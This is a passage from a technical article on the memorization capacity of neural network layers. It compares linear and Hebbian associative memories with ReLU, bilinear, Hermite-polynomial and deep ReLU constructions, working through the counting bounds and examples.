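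These ceilings come from a counting argument and are not sharp thresholds. They limit how many different maps a layer can compute, which limits facts only indirectly. Barnfield and colleagues proved a threshold for linear memories that supplies the missing constant and logarithm, but counting features gives neither for the other layers. Known theorems can also require much more than the count suggests. Nichani and colleagues prove that an MLP with a polynomial activation can store a number of facts close to its number of weights if $d \geq N^\epsilon$ for some fixed $\epsilon$ and the activation's degree exceeds $2/\epsilon$. For a million facts at $d = 100$, $\epsilon$ is $1/3$ and the degree must be at least 7, although degree 4 already provides 442 million useful parameters.

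### Answers that many keys share

Suppose every answer is yes or no. A linear memory answers yes when $(v_\text{yes} - v_\text{no})^\top W k$ is positive. This expression equals $w \cdot k$, where $w = W^\top(v_\text{yes} - v_\text{no})$ is a vector of $d$ numbers. The matrix $W$ affects the answers only through $w$, so the memory is a single linear classifier and the other $d^2 - d$ degrees of freedom are unused.

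Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how many labelings such a classifier can produce. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks*, restate the theorem for a classifier that acts on any $n$ features of the input. If the $N$ feature vectors are in general position, meaning that any $n$ of them are linearly independent, the number of yes/no fact sets that some $w$ stores is

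$$C(N, n) = 2\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\binom{N-1}{j}.$$

The formula follows from adding one key at a time. Each fact set that the classifier can store for the first $N$ keys extends to the new key with at least one answer. Both answers work exactly when some $w$ that stores the fact set is perpendicular to the new key. The vectors perpendicular to the new key form a space of $n-1$ dimensions, so both answers work for $C(N, n-1)$ of the fact sets. This gives $C(N+1, n) = C(N, n) + C(N, n-1)$, which the sum above satisfies.

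Dividing by $2^N$ gives the share of all yes/no fact sets that the classifier can store. It equals the probability of getting at most $n-1$ heads in $N-1$ tosses of a fair coin. Since half the tosses come up heads on average, the share drops from nearly one to nearly zero around $N = 2n$, where it is exactly one half. A linear memory with $d = 100$ can store about 93% of fact sets with 180 keys, but only about 9% of those with 220.

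A matrix with 10,000 weights therefore stores about 200 random yes/no facts, or 0.02 bits per weight. At $d = 1{,}000$ the figure falls to 0.002, because doubling $d$ doubles the number of facts but quadruples the number of weights. According to the limiting formula, this larger matrix could hold 46,500 one-to-one facts, compared with about 2,000 yes/no facts, even though each yes/no fact contains far less information.

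Nonlinear features raise the limit because the theorem depends only on $n$. The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) gives the same rule for polynomial features, that the expected maximum number of separable patterns is twice the number of features. At $d = 100$ there are 5,050 products of coordinates. These are in general position for almost every choice of keys, so the best quadratic function stores about $2 \times 5{,}050 = 10{,}100$ yes/no facts.

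A bilinear MLP needs only 100 hidden units for this, not 5,050. A yes/no answer depends on a single quadratic function of the key, $k^\top Q k$ for some symmetric matrix $Q$. Any such function is a weighted sum of at most $d$ squares $(u_i \cdot k)^2$, where the $u_i$ are the eigenvectors of $Q$. One hidden unit can compute each square, because a square is the product of a linear term with itself. The MLP therefore stores 10,100 facts in 30,000 weights, or about 0.34 bits per weight, compared with 0.02 for the matrix.

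Cover's limit also constrains memories with more than two values. Suppose there are $M$ equally common values and the fact set is random. Pick any two of the values. About $2N/M$ keys have one of the two as their answer, and a linear memory has to separate these keys with the single vector $W^\top(v_i - v_j)$. It follows that $2N/M$ can be at most about $2d$, so

$$N \lesssim Md.$$

With 10 values at $d = 100$, no matrix can be expected to store more than about 1,000 random facts. The bound is loose for large $M$, because it only requires the right value to outscore one rival at a time, while recall requires it to outscore all of them at once. When $M$ reaches $d$, the bound allows $d^2$ facts, and the number of weights becomes the tighter constraint. The limit also depends on how many keys share each value. If two values each belong to a fifth of the keys, the same argument limits the memory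 to about $5d$ facts, even if there are thousands of other values.

In *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories*, Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti (2023) similarly found that error depends on how many keys share the most popular value. They study Hebbian memories in which each fact can have its own weight, $W = \sum_i q_i\, v_{f(i)} k_i^\top$. With equal weights and random embeddings, the expected error rate is at least 5% once at least $3(d+1)$ keys share the most popular value. In a simulation with 100 keys and five values, the error was high when $d$ was below 100 and fell quickly to zero above it. They conclude that a matrix with $d^2$ parameters memorizes only about $d/\log d$ associations.

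This result is consistent with the $d^2$ capacity in the previous section because the two concern different fact sets. As Giorlandino and colleagues point out, Cabannes and colleagues keep the number of possible outputs fixed as $d$ grows, which is closer to ordinary classification. The lower bounds of Cabannes and colleagues also apply only to weighted Hebbian matrices, which leaves open whether a better matrix could avoid them. Cover's theorem mostly settles this question, because its limit holds for every matrix. But that limit is for storing all the facts, so a good matrix might still get most of them right when their number is somewhat above the limit.

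The waste affects how quickly error falls as a memory grows. Cabannes and colleagues let the $x$-th most frequent key appear with probability proportional to $x^{-\beta}$, where $\beta > 1$, a common model of word frequencies. Weighting each fact by its frequency gives an error of about $d^{-(\beta-1)/2\beta}$. Storing only the $d$ or so most frequent facts, with equal weight, gives $d^{-(\beta-1)}$ up to logarithmic factors, and no other weighting does better in the worst case. For $\beta = 2$, these errors are $d^{-1/4}$ and $d^{-1}$. Storing the rare facts evidently adds more error through cross-talk than it removes.

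Nichani and colleagues prove that the loss of a memory with $B$ bits can't fall faster than $B^{-(\beta-1)}$, and they note that an MLP reaches this rate, up to logarithms, by storing the most frequent facts. When $\beta = 2$, reducing the error tenfold takes about ten times as many weights in the MLP, but a hundred times as many in the Hebbian matrix, because its dimension must grow tenfold.

When there are few values, a low-rank matrix can store the same facts as a full matrix in fewer weights. Only the differences between value vectors affect which score is highest, and $M$ values have at most $M - 1$ independent differences. Any part of the output perpendicular to all of them adds the same amount to every score, so deleting it changes no answer. For $M \leq d$, a matrix of rank $M - 1$ can therefore store everything a full matrix can. Written as a product $BA$ of width $M - 1$, it has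 $2(M-1)d$ weights. For yes/no facts at $d = 100$, this means 200 weights for 200 facts, or 1 bit per weight, which is more than the bilinear MLP above stores per weight. But the number of facts is still 200, and widening the product doesn't raise it. Storing 10,000 yes/no facts at this $d$ requires changing the features or the embeddings.

When Cabannes and colleagues also trained the embeddings, two dimensions were enough for all 100 keys and five values, because keys with the same answer moved to the same region of the plane. They regard this as unrealistic when many parts of a network share the embeddings.

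### Keys that are sums of a subject and a relation

A language model often has to combine a subject with a relation, as in "Anna's birthplace". The simplest way to represent the pair is to add the two embeddings, and in one of the constructions by Nichani and colleagues an attention layer passes exactly this sum to the MLP. A linear memory handles such keys badly, because its score for value $v$ is additive:

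$$v^\top W(s + r) = v^\top W s + v^\top W r.$$

The subject contributes one amount to the score and the relation another, and neither amount depends on the other. Suppose that Anna was born in Rome and died in Paris, while Boris was born in Paris and died in Rome. Let $a$ and $b$ be the embeddings of the two people, $r$ the embedding of "birthplace" and $t$ that of "place of death". With $w = W^\top(v_\text{Rome} - v_\text{Paris})$, the memory has to satisfy

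$$w\cdot(a + r) > 0, \qquad w\cdot(b + t) > 0, \qquad w\cdot(a + t) < 0, \qquad w\cdot(b + r) < 0.$$

Adding the first two inequalities gives $w\cdot(a + b + r + t) > 0$, while adding the last two gives $w\cdot(a + b + r + t) < 0$. No matrix satisfies both, whatever the dimension or embeddings. This is the exclusive-or pattern, in which changing either input flips the answer. Adding a constant to the scores doesn't help because it would appear twice in each sum.

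A bilinear MLP can store all four facts with a single hidden unit if the four key embeddings are linearly independent, as random ones are for $d \geq 4$. Some vector $p$ then satisfies $p \cdot k = 1$ for the keys about Anna and $-1$ for the keys about Boris, and another vector $q$ satisfies $q \cdot k = 1$ for birthplaces and $-1$ for places of death. The hidden unit $(p \cdot k)(q \cdot k)$ is positive for the two keys whose answer is Rome and negative for the two whose answer is Paris. If the unit's column of $B$ is $v_\text{Rome} - v_\text{Paris}$, the layer gives the correct answer for each key.

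A ReLU can do the same by correcting a linear map. Let $z = p\cdot k + q \cdot k$. The table shows how much each part adds to Rome's lead over Paris.

| Key | Answer | $z$ | Linear part, $-z-1$ | ReLU part, $2\max(0, z)$ | Total | Product $(p \cdot k)(q \cdot k)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, birthplace | Rome | 2 | −3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Anna, place of death | Paris | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
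| Boris, birthplace | Paris | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Boris, place of death | Rome | −2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The linear part gets three facts right, and the ReLU unit is active only for the fourth. The constant $-1$ is linear in these keys, because some vector has inner product 1 with both people and 0 with both relations. The total equals $\max(0, z) + \max(0, -z) - 1$, so an MLP with no separate linear path needs three ReLU units, one for each max term and one for the constant.

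With two subjects and two relations, a linear map can store all of the 16 possible fact sets except exclusive-or and its reverse. The four keys satisfy $(a+r) + (b+t) = (a+t) + (b+r)$, so they span only three dimensions, and any three of them are independent. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends Cover's formula to inputs with such dependencies, and in this case the formula gives $C(4, 3) = 14$ storable fact sets.

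A linear map cannot store most larger fact sets. Keys made from $S$ subjects and $R$ relations span at most $S + R - 1$ dimensions for any $d$. According to the same theorem, when $N$ inputs span $n$ dimensions but some $n of them are linearly dependent, fewer than $C(N, n)$ labelings are linearly separable. With 10 subjects, 10 relations and a yes/no answer for each of the 100 pairs, the keys span 19 dimensions. $C(100, 19)/2^{100}$ is about $5 \times 10^{-11}$, so a linear memory can store fewer than one in ten billion of these fact sets, however large $d$ is.

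A small bilinear MLP can store every one of them, and it needs only one hidden unit per relation. One factor in each unit is 1 if the key contains that relation and 0 otherwise, and the other is $+1$ or $-1$ according to the subject's answer for that relation. Only the unit for the key's relation therefore contributes to the output. With 20 independent embeddings in 20 dimensions, storing 100 facts takes 10 hidden units and 600 weights.

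Additive scores are less limiting when different relations have different sets of possible answers. For example, no capital city is also a president, so the embedding of "France" can raise the scores of both its capital and its president, the embedding of "capital" can raise the scores of all capitals, and only Paris receives both increases. Nichani and colleagues assume disjoint answer sets of this kind, which is why their task can also be solved with attention alone. The assumption fails for pairs of relations whose answers can overlap, such as birthplace and place of death, or author and editor.

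In their theorem for the version with an MLP, the width $m$ replaces $d$ as the limit on how many facts can share an answer. With a polynomial activation of high enough degree, the MLP needs about as many weights as there are facts, and $m$ must be at least the number of facts that share any one answer, both up to logarithmic factors. A linear memory can give the same answer to only about $d$ keys when answers are equally common. The designer can raise the MLP's limit by increasing $m$, without changing the embeddings.

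### What each additional fact costs

The simplest nonlinear memory shows that escaping the limits of a matrix need not make a layer efficient. Cabannes and colleagues describe a ReLU memory with one hidden unit per fact:

$$F(k) = \sum_i v_{f(i)}\,\max(0,\; k_i \cdot k - \eta).$$

If no two stored keys have an inner product above $\eta$, and $\eta$ is below 1, then a stored key activates only its own unit. The output is the right value multiplied by $1 - \eta$, with no cross-talk. Because nearly perpendicular keys are plentiful, this works for about $e^{\eta^2 d/4}$ facts, with or without shared answers. But each fact needs its own row of $A$ and column of $B$, a total of $2d$ weights. For yes/no facts, this is four times as many weights per fact as a full matrix uses at Cover's limit, and the matrix is already wasteful. The nonlinear memory's only advantage here is that it can store more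 facts if we add units.

Trained MLPs store many more facts per weight. Nichani and colleagues trained ReLU MLPs on fact sets in which every key has one of 32 values, and searched for the largest set each MLP could learn with at least 99% accuracy. The size of this set grew in proportion to $md$, and hence to the number of weights. For one-to-one fact sets, $md$ had to grow as $N\log N$. The counting bound predicts both patterns, since each fact takes $\log_2 32 = 5$ bits in the first case and $\log_2 N$ bits in the second. A linear memory could not match the first pattern at fixed $d$, because Cover's limit restricts it to about $32d$ facts.

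If a one-to-one fact set with isotropic keys fits within the $d^2$ weights of a matrix, the counting bound implies that a nonlinearity can increase capacity by at most a constant factor at fixed precision. If the fact set is too large for $d^2$ weights, maps many more than $d$ keys to the same answer, or contains the exclusive-or pattern, extra linear layers don't help, and storing it requires nonlinear features or different embeddings.

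## ReLU memories, from one neuron per fact to nearly one weight per fact

A ReLU MLP with $2md$ weights has $m$ hidden units. If each unit is used for a single fact, each fact takes $2d$ weights, or 2,000 at $d = 1{,}000$. A more efficient memory has to use each unit for about $d$ facts. Of the several ways to do this, some are exact but fragile, while others are noisy but easier to learn.

### One hidden unit per fact

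In the one-unit-per-fact memory of Cabannes and colleagues, described earlier, the rows of $A$ are the keys, the columns of $B$ are their values, and every unit has bias $-\eta$. Among 4,000 random unit-length keys at $d = 1{,}000$, the largest inner product between two keys is about 0.18, so $\eta = 0.2$ leaves only the unit whose key matches the input active.

This layer has the common width $m = 4d$ and 8 million weights. Its 4,000 one-to-one facts contain about 48,000 bits, or 0.006 bits per weight, while a single matrix with one million weights can hold 46,500 such facts. But the memory is easy to edit, because replacing one column of $B$ changes only one fact. It also tolerates noise. A random disturbance of length 0.3 changes the inner product with any other key by only about 0.01, so at worst a wrong unit becomes weakly active.

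One unit per fact is enough for nearly any activation. *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues, 2020) proves that $N$ hidden units can fit $N$ arbitrary numbers exactly if the activation is not a polynomial. A unit's responses to the $N$ keys form a vector of $N$ numbers. For a non-polynomial activation, the vectors of all possible units span the whole $N$-dimensional space, so we can choose $N$ units whose vectors are linearly independent. Their responses form an invertible matrix $\Phi$, with one row per unit and one column per key. If the columns of $V$ are the keys' values, then $B = V\Phi^{-1}$ gives exact recall. The same $N$ units work for all $d$ output coordinates.

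Interpretability research has long described MLPs in similar terms. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) treats the MLP's output as a sum of the columns of $B$, each weighted by the activation of its hidden unit. It calls the rows of $A$ keys and the columns of $B$ values, so the hidden width is the number of memories. It conjectures that each key detects one or more patterns in the preceding text, and that the matching value represents the distribution of words that follow. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same description.

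In the one-unit-per-fact memory, these rows and columns are the keys and values of the stored facts. But any MLP's output is a sum over hidden units, even when every unit contributes to every fact. The formula therefore doesn't show that facts are stored in individual units, and Garcia and colleagues argue that models that assume this underestimate capacity.

In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) use a memory of this localized kind for keys that are sums of a subject and a relation. All embeddings are orthogonal, the activation is $z^2$, and each relation matches $n$ subjects one-to-one with $n$ answers. Each pair of a subject and an answer has one hidden unit. The unit's row is the subject's embedding plus the embeddings of all relations that link the two, and its column is the answer's embedding.

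Suppose the query is "Anna" plus "birthplace" and the correct answer is Rome. The unit for Anna and Rome matches both parts of the query, so its inner product is 2 and its activation is 4. A wrong answer such as Paris gets 1 from the unit for Anna and Paris, and 1 from the unit for Paris and whoever was born there. Rome therefore scores 4 and Paris scores 2. Two more units per pair recover the relation from the subject and answer, and the subject from the relation and answer, which brings the width to $3n^2$.

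With 100 subjects, 100 answers and 100 relations, this memory stores 10,000 facts in 30,000 hidden units. Orthogonal embeddings require more than 300 dimensions, so the layer has about 18 million weights, or 1,800 per fact. With fewer relations the width stays the same, but many units belong to subject-answer pairs that no relation links, and these units could be left out. Huang and colleagues chose the design to simplify their analysis of fine-tuning. They note that without orthogonality, the number of weights could grow almost in proportion to the number of facts.

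### About d facts per hidden unit

In 1988, Eric Baum showed how one hidden unit can store about $d$ yes/no facts. His argument, which Bubeck and colleagues restate, uses threshold units. Each unit outputs 1 if the inner product of its weights and the input exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The argument requires that no hyperplane contain more than $d$ of the keys, which is true of random keys.

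1. Take the rarer answer, say yes. At most $N/2$ keys have it. Divide them into groups of $d$.
2. For each group, find the hyperplane $u \cdot k = b$ that passes through its $d$ keys. No other key lies on it.
3. Give two threshold units the same row $u$ and the thresholds $b - \tau$ and $b + \tau$. The first minus the second is 1 in a thin slab around the hyperplane and 0 elsewhere. Make $\tau$ small enough that the slab contains only the keys of this group.
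4. Add up the slabs. The sum is 1 for every yes and 0 for every no.

The memory uses about $N/(2d)$ groups of two units each, or about $N/d$ units, plus at most three for rounding and swapping the answers. At $d = 100$, storing 10,000 yes/no facts takes about 100 units, whose rows contain about 10,000 weights in total, or roughly one per fact.

ReLU units need slightly more. With $z = u \cdot k - b$, the combination $\max(0, z+\tau) - 2\max(0, z) + \max(0, z-\tau)$ is a tent that equals $\tau$ on the hyperplane and 0 outside the slab. With three units per group and a single extra unit for a constant, a ReLU MLP stores the same 10,000 facts in about 30,200 weights, counting both matrices. That is 0.33 bits per weight, almost the same as the bilinear MLP described earlier. The bilinear MLP was already at its limit for $d = 100$, but the ReLU MLP can store more facts with more slabs.

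Bubeck and colleagues extend the argument from yes/no answers to arbitrary numbers. They start from a pair of ReLU units with nearly identical rows, $u$ and $u + sw$. For a small enough step $s$,

$$\frac{\max(0,\,(u + sw)\cdot k - b) - \max(0,\,u\cdot k - b)}{s} = \begin{cases} w\cdot k & \text{if } u\cdot k > b,\\ 0 & \text{if } u \cdot k < b,\end{cases}$$

for every stored key that is not on the boundary. The pair acts as a linear function that one side of a hyperplane switches on. Subtracting a second pair with a slightly higher threshold leaves $w \cdot k$ inside a slab and 0 outside it. The slab contains $d$ keys, and $w$ has $d$ entries, so solving $d$ linear equations gives each key its own number. With four units per slab, $4\lceil N/d \rceil$ units fit $N$ arbitrary numbers. The order $N/d$ is the best possible, since $N$ independent numbers need at least $N$ adjustable weights.

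The slabs have to be extremely thin. For random keys, Bubeck and colleagues estimate that $s$ must be of order $1/(N\sqrt d)$, which is about $10^{-5}$ for 10,000 keys at $d = 100$. Slabs this thin cause two problems that a memory with one unit per fact avoids. The layer subtracts two almost equal activations and multiplies the difference by about 100,000, but sixteen-bit floating-point numbers have only about three significant digits, so they could not represent the difference. A slightly disturbed key would also fall outside its slab, and the layer would lose the fact.

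Bubeck and colleagues measure this fragility by multiplying each row's length, including its bias, by the size of its output weight, then adding up the results. For random keys and yes/no labels, the slab network's total is at least of order $N^2/\sqrt d$, while any network that fits such labels even roughly needs a total of at least order $\sqrt N$. In the example above, these lower bounds are about $10^7$ and 100.

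### Exact vector outputs

The slab networks output a single number, but a transformer layer has to output a vector with $d$ coordinates. Reproducing $N$ value vectors exactly means fitting $Nd$ numbers, which takes at least $Nd$ weights. Each output coordinate needs its own $w$ in every slab, so a slab for $d$ keys needs about $2d$ units and the whole layer needs about $2N$ units, twice as many as with one unit per fact.

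Dugan and colleagues also point out that any construction that outputs the target vectors exactly needs order $dN$ weights, compared with the $N\log M$ of the counting bound. To use fewer weights, a layer must exploit the fact that argmax decoding only needs the right value to score highest. Dugan and colleagues do this by using gated units to compute a short code for each value exactly. Nichani and colleagues instead allow cross-talk in the output, as a Hebbian matrix does, and use the hidden units to reduce it.

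### Random hyperplanes

The slab construction chooses every hyperplane to fit the keys. In a second construction, Bubeck and colleagues draw the hyperplanes at random and fit only the small changes $w$. They build the network from pairs of ReLU units, adding one pair at a time:

1. Draw a random Gaussian row $u$. The pair is active for the roughly half of the keys with $u \cdot k > 0$.
2. Let $r_i$ be the error that the network still makes on key $k_i$. Set $w = \sum r_i k_i$, where the sum is over the active keys.
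3. Add a small multiple of the pair's output to the network, and compute the errors again.

The vector $w$ in the second step is a Hebbian sum of the active keys, weighted by their remaining errors. It has $d$ adjustable entries to correct $N$ errors, so each pair removes a fraction of order $d/N$ of the squared error, up to logarithmic factors. About $N/d$ pairs therefore reduce the error by a constant factor.

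A plain linear memory built this way would soon stop improving. The random hyperplanes prevent this, as the average effect of one key on another shows. If two unit-length keys have inner product $t$, both are active with probability $\frac14 + \frac{\arcsin t}{2\pi}$. The average contribution of one key's error to the output for the other is therefore proportional to

$$t\left(\frac14 + \frac{\arcsin t}{2\pi}\right) = \frac{t}{4} + \frac{t^2}{2\pi} + \frac{t^4}{12\pi} + \ldots$$

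The first term is the same as in a linear memory. The matrix of all inner products $t$ has rank at most $d$, so this term can correct errors in at most $d$ independent directions. High powers of $t$ are 1 for a key with itself and almost 0 for two different keys, so their matrix is close to the identity and can correct any pattern of errors.

To reduce the squared error to a fraction $\theta$ of its initial size, Bubeck and colleagues need a number of units of order

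$$\frac{N}{d}\,\log\frac1\theta\,\cdot\frac{\log 2N}{\log(1/\gamma)},$$

where $\gamma$ is the largest inner product between two keys in absolute value. For 10,000 random keys at $d = 1{,}000$, the last factor is about 6. With labels of $+1$ and $-1$, a single wrong sign contributes at least 1 to a squared error that starts at $N$. Reducing $\theta$ below $1/N$ therefore makes every answer right, at the cost of another factor of $\log N$.

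The random construction still relies on a tiny step $s$, and its total weight is at least of order $N\sqrt N$. Bubeck and colleagues remove most of this excess weight with a third construction. When the step is large, the higher-order terms in the pair's response are no longer negligible. The third construction cancels them by letting the step range over complex numbers $a$ of size 1. The average of $a^{-1}a^j$ over the unit circle is zero unless $j = 1$, so only the linear term remains. Bubeck and colleagues then replace the complex units with ordinary ReLU units.

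The resulting network has a total weight close to the minimum, which is of order $\sqrt N$, but its number of units grows as $1/\theta$ instead of $\log(1/\theta)$. It can get 99% of yes/no answers right with about $100N/d$ units, up to logarithmic factors. For perfect recall, the guarantee would require about $N^2/d$ units, which is more than one per fact.

### A Hebbian memory with a higher power

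The theorem of Nichani and colleagues for MLPs uses high powers of the inner product directly. Their simplest version leaves the rows $a_i$ of $A$ random and Gaussian, and stores the facts in the columns of $B$:

$$b_i = \frac1m\sum_j h_p(a_i\cdot k_j)\,v_{f(j)}.$$

Here $h_p$ is the Hermite polynomial of degree $p$. The first three are $h_0 = 1$, $h_1 = z$ and $h_2 = (z^2 - 1)/\sqrt2$. Under a standard Gaussian, Hermite polynomials of different degrees are uncorrelated. More generally, for a Gaussian row $a$ and two unit-length vectors $x$ and $y$, the average of $h_p(a \cdot x)\,h_r(a \cdot y)$ is $(x \cdot y)^p$ if $r = p$ and zero otherwise.

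Any reasonable activation is a sum of Hermite polynomials, $\sigma(z) = \sum_r c_r h_r(z)$. Multiplying it by $h_p$ and averaging over many hidden units therefore picks out the term of degree $p$, and the output of the layer is

$$F(k) = \sum_j v_{f(j)}\left[\frac1m\sum_i h_p(a_i\cdot k_j)\,\sigma(a_i\cdot k)\right] \approx c_p\sum_j (k_j\cdot k)^p\,v_{f(j)}.$$

This is a Hebbian memory with $(k_j \cdot k)^p$ in place of $k_j \cdot k$. Raising the inner product to the power $p$ leaves a stored key's inner product with itself at 1 and makes its inner products with other keys much smaller. Nichani and colleagues compare this memory to the polynomial memories that Dmitry Krotov and John Hopfield introduced in 2016.

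The table shows the effect for a million one-to-one facts at $d = 100$, assuming the layer has enough hidden units to compute the power exactly. The correct value scores about 1 in every row.

| Power $p$ | Typical size of $(k_j \cdot k)^p$ | Standard deviation of a wrong score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 0.00003 | 0.003 |

Storing all the facts requires the right score to exceed $2\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations, by the same argument that gave the Hebbian matrix its constant of 8. For a million facts, this is about 10.5 standard deviations. Of the third and fifth powers, only the fifth meets this condition.

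With a limited number of hidden units, the average in brackets has a random error of about $1/\sqrt m$ for each stored fact. Each wrong score includes the sum of $N$ such errors, each multiplied by an inner product between two values, which is about $1/\sqrt d$. Wrong scores therefore have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{N/(md)}$. Once $p$ is high enough, the product $md$, which is half the number of weights, limits capacity.

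In the best case, when the activation is itself $h_p$, the condition, with its constant, is $md > 8N\log N$, which means about 220 weights per fact for a million facts. Using one unit per fact takes $2d$ weights per fact, so by this estimate the Hermite memory uses fewer weights only when $d$ is above about 110. At $d = 1{,}000$ it uses about a ninth as many.

### The linearized network

The proof uses a more complicated layer. Nichani and colleagues attribute the change to "technical reasons", but their variance calculation shows that it also helps when many keys share a value. In the simple version, the errors are small because different values are nearly perpendicular. If $C$ keys share a wrong value, however, their errors reach that value's score at full strength and add about $C/m$ to the score's variance. With only 32 values, $C$ is about $N/32$, so the number of hidden units would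 have to grow in proportion to $N$, regardless of $d$.

The remedy is to store the facts as small changes to $A$. Start with random rows $a_i$ and random columns $b_i$, change each row to $a_i + s q_i$ for a small step $s$, and multiply the columns by $1/s$. The output is then

$$F(k) = \frac1s\sum_i b_i\,\sigma(a_i\cdot k) + \sum_i b_i\,\sigma'(a_i\cdot k)\,(q_i\cdot k) + \ldots,$$

where the omitted terms vanish as $s$ goes to zero. The first sum contains no facts and grows as $s$ shrinks. The proof doesn't mention it, but giving each unit a partner with the unchanged row $a_i$ and the opposite output weight cancels it, as in the ReLU pairs of Bubeck and colleagues. This doubles the width, which makes no difference to a result about orders of magnitude.

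The second sum is the linearized network, or neural tangent kernel (NTK) network, which is linear in the changes $q_i$. In matrix form it is $B\,(Qk \odot \sigma'(Ak))$, a gated MLP whose gate is the derivative of the activation. For ReLU the gate is a step function, which is the switch in the pairs above.

Nichani and colleagues set

$$q_i = \frac1m\sum_j h_p(a_i\cdot k_j)\,(b_i\cdot v_{f(j)})\,k_j.$$

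In the average over hidden units, the random columns turn $b_i\,(b_i \cdot v_{f(j)})$ into $v_{f(j)}$. The Hermite polynomial and the gate produce $(k_j \cdot k)^p$, and $q_i \cdot k$ contributes one more factor of $k_j \cdot k$. The result is again a Hebbian memory, now with the power $p + 1$.

The extra factor also makes each hidden unit's error smaller. Every term that involves another fact now contains $k_j \cdot k$, which is about $1/\sqrt d$ regardless of the values, so the variance from the limited number of units is of order $N/(md)$ even when many keys share a value. The theorem therefore doesn't require the fact set to be one-to-one, unlike the theorem for linear memories.

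The NTK form is also easier to learn. Its output is linear in $Q$, so fitting $Q$ by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss is a convex problem with no poor local minima. One gradient step from $Q = 0$ on the correlation loss gives, up to a constant, the formula for $q_i$ with $\sigma'$ in place of $h_p$. For ReLU with a scalar output, this is the sum over active keys that Bubeck and colleagues use.

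### What the theorem requires

The proof bounds the variance of a margin, up to constants, by

$$\frac1d + \frac{(2p)^{p+1}N}{d^{p+1}} + \frac{2^{3q+3p}N}{md},$$

where $q$ is the degree of the activation. The first term comes from the overlap between the right value and a wrong one. The second is the cross-talk that would remain with infinitely many hidden units, and the third comes from having only $m$ of them.

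As mentioned earlier, the theorem assumes that $d \geq N^\epsilon$ for some fixed $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, and that the activation is a polynomial of degree $q = C_2/\epsilon$ with $C_2 > 2$. Its Hermite coefficients $c_0, \ldots, c_q$ must also all be nonzero. The proof chooses $p = 2\lceil 1/\epsilon\rceil$, which makes $d^p$ at least $N^2$, so the second term becomes negligible for large $N$. The layer then stores the whole fact set with probability at least $1 - \delta$ when

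$$md \;\gtrsim\; N\,\bigl(C_3\log(MN/\delta)\bigr)^{C_4/\epsilon}.$$

The power of the logarithm comes from the same polynomial inequality as in the theorem for linear memories. The inequality becomes weaker as the degree of the margin rises, and here that degree grows with $q$. The exponent in the proof is $4q + 4$, which is at least 32 for a million one-to-one facts at $d = 100$, where $q$ must be at least 7. With $\delta = 1\%$ the logarithm is also about 32, so the guarantee requires around $10^{48}$ times as many weights as facts. It proves how capacity grows as $N$ and $d$ increase together, but it is too loose to be useful for a layer of realistic size. In experiments the construction needs far fewer weights than the guarantee requires, though still many more than a trained MLP.

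The gap of $\log^{11}N$ mentioned earlier assumes $N\log^{12}N$ parameters, which corresponds to $q = 2$ in this formula. The theorem requires $q > 2/\epsilon$, which is more than 2 even when $d$ is almost as large as $N$, so the proven bound leaves a wider gap.

The theorem does not cover ReLU, which is not a polynomial and also lacks the coefficients that the construction needs. ReLU equals $z/2 + |z|/2$, and $|z|$ is even, so ReLU's only nonzero Hermite coefficient of odd degree is $c_1$. The construction takes its signal from $c_{p+1}$, which has odd degree because $p$ is even. An odd $p$ would give ReLU a nonzero signal, but the coefficients $(k_j \cdot k)^{p+1}$ would then all be positive and no longer average to zero, so the proof would have to handle the cross-talk differently. Nichani and colleagues found that $md$ grows as $N\log N$ in trained ReLU MLPs, which suggests that the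 exclusion of ReLU reflects a limitation of the proof and not of ReLU layers.

### Deep networks with about √N weights

The constructions so far use at least about one weight per fact, but a ReLU network with many layers can use far fewer. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) constructs a network that memorizes $N$ labels with about $\sqrt N$ weights, up to logarithmic factors. The network has 12 units per layer and about $\sqrt N$ layers. The keys must be some minimum distance apart, and $d$ can be at most of order $\sqrt N$, since the first layer alone needs $d$ weights.

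The network works in three stages:

1. It projects the keys onto a line and stretches the line until any two keys are at least 2 apart. Rounding a key's position down to an integer then still identifies it.
2. It divides the line into about $\sqrt{N\log N}$ intervals with about $\sqrt{N/\log N}$ keys each. Each interval has two very long integers among the network's weights. One contains the positions of all the interval's keys, written one after another in binary, and the other contains their labels in the same order. For a given input, this stage outputs the input's position and the two integers for its interval.
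3. It reads the two integers piece by piece. When a stored position matches the input's position, it outputs the label at the same place in the second integer.

The third stage uses a tent-shaped function that a few ReLU units can compute. Applying it repeatedly extracts a number's binary digits one at a time, so longer integers need more layers. The network saves parameters because all intervals share this chain of layers. It needs a few weights for each of the roughly $\sqrt N$ intervals and one chain of roughly $\sqrt N$ layers for decoding.

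Suppose 10,000 unit-length keys at $d = 100$ are at least 0.5 apart, and each has one of 1,024 possible labels. The second stage uses about 300 intervals of 33 keys. A position takes 36 bits and a label takes 10, so each interval needs an integer of about 1,200 bits for its positions and another of about 330 bits for its labels. The integers for all the intervals total about 460,000 bits. Only 100,000 of those are for labels, and the rest are for the positions of the keys, which the network also has to store.

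These long integers keep the network within the counting bound, and Vardi and colleagues prove they are unavoidable. There are at most $2^{O(Pb + P\log P)}$ different networks with $P$ weights of $b$ bits each, where the term $P\log P$ accounts for which units are connected. A network with only $N^{1-\epsilon}$ weights therefore needs about $N^\epsilon$ bits per weight to produce all $2^N$ yes/no labelings of $N$ keys. For any $\epsilon$ up to $1/2$, they construct a network that matches this up to logarithmic factors. Beyond $1/2$, more precision no longer reduces the number of weights.

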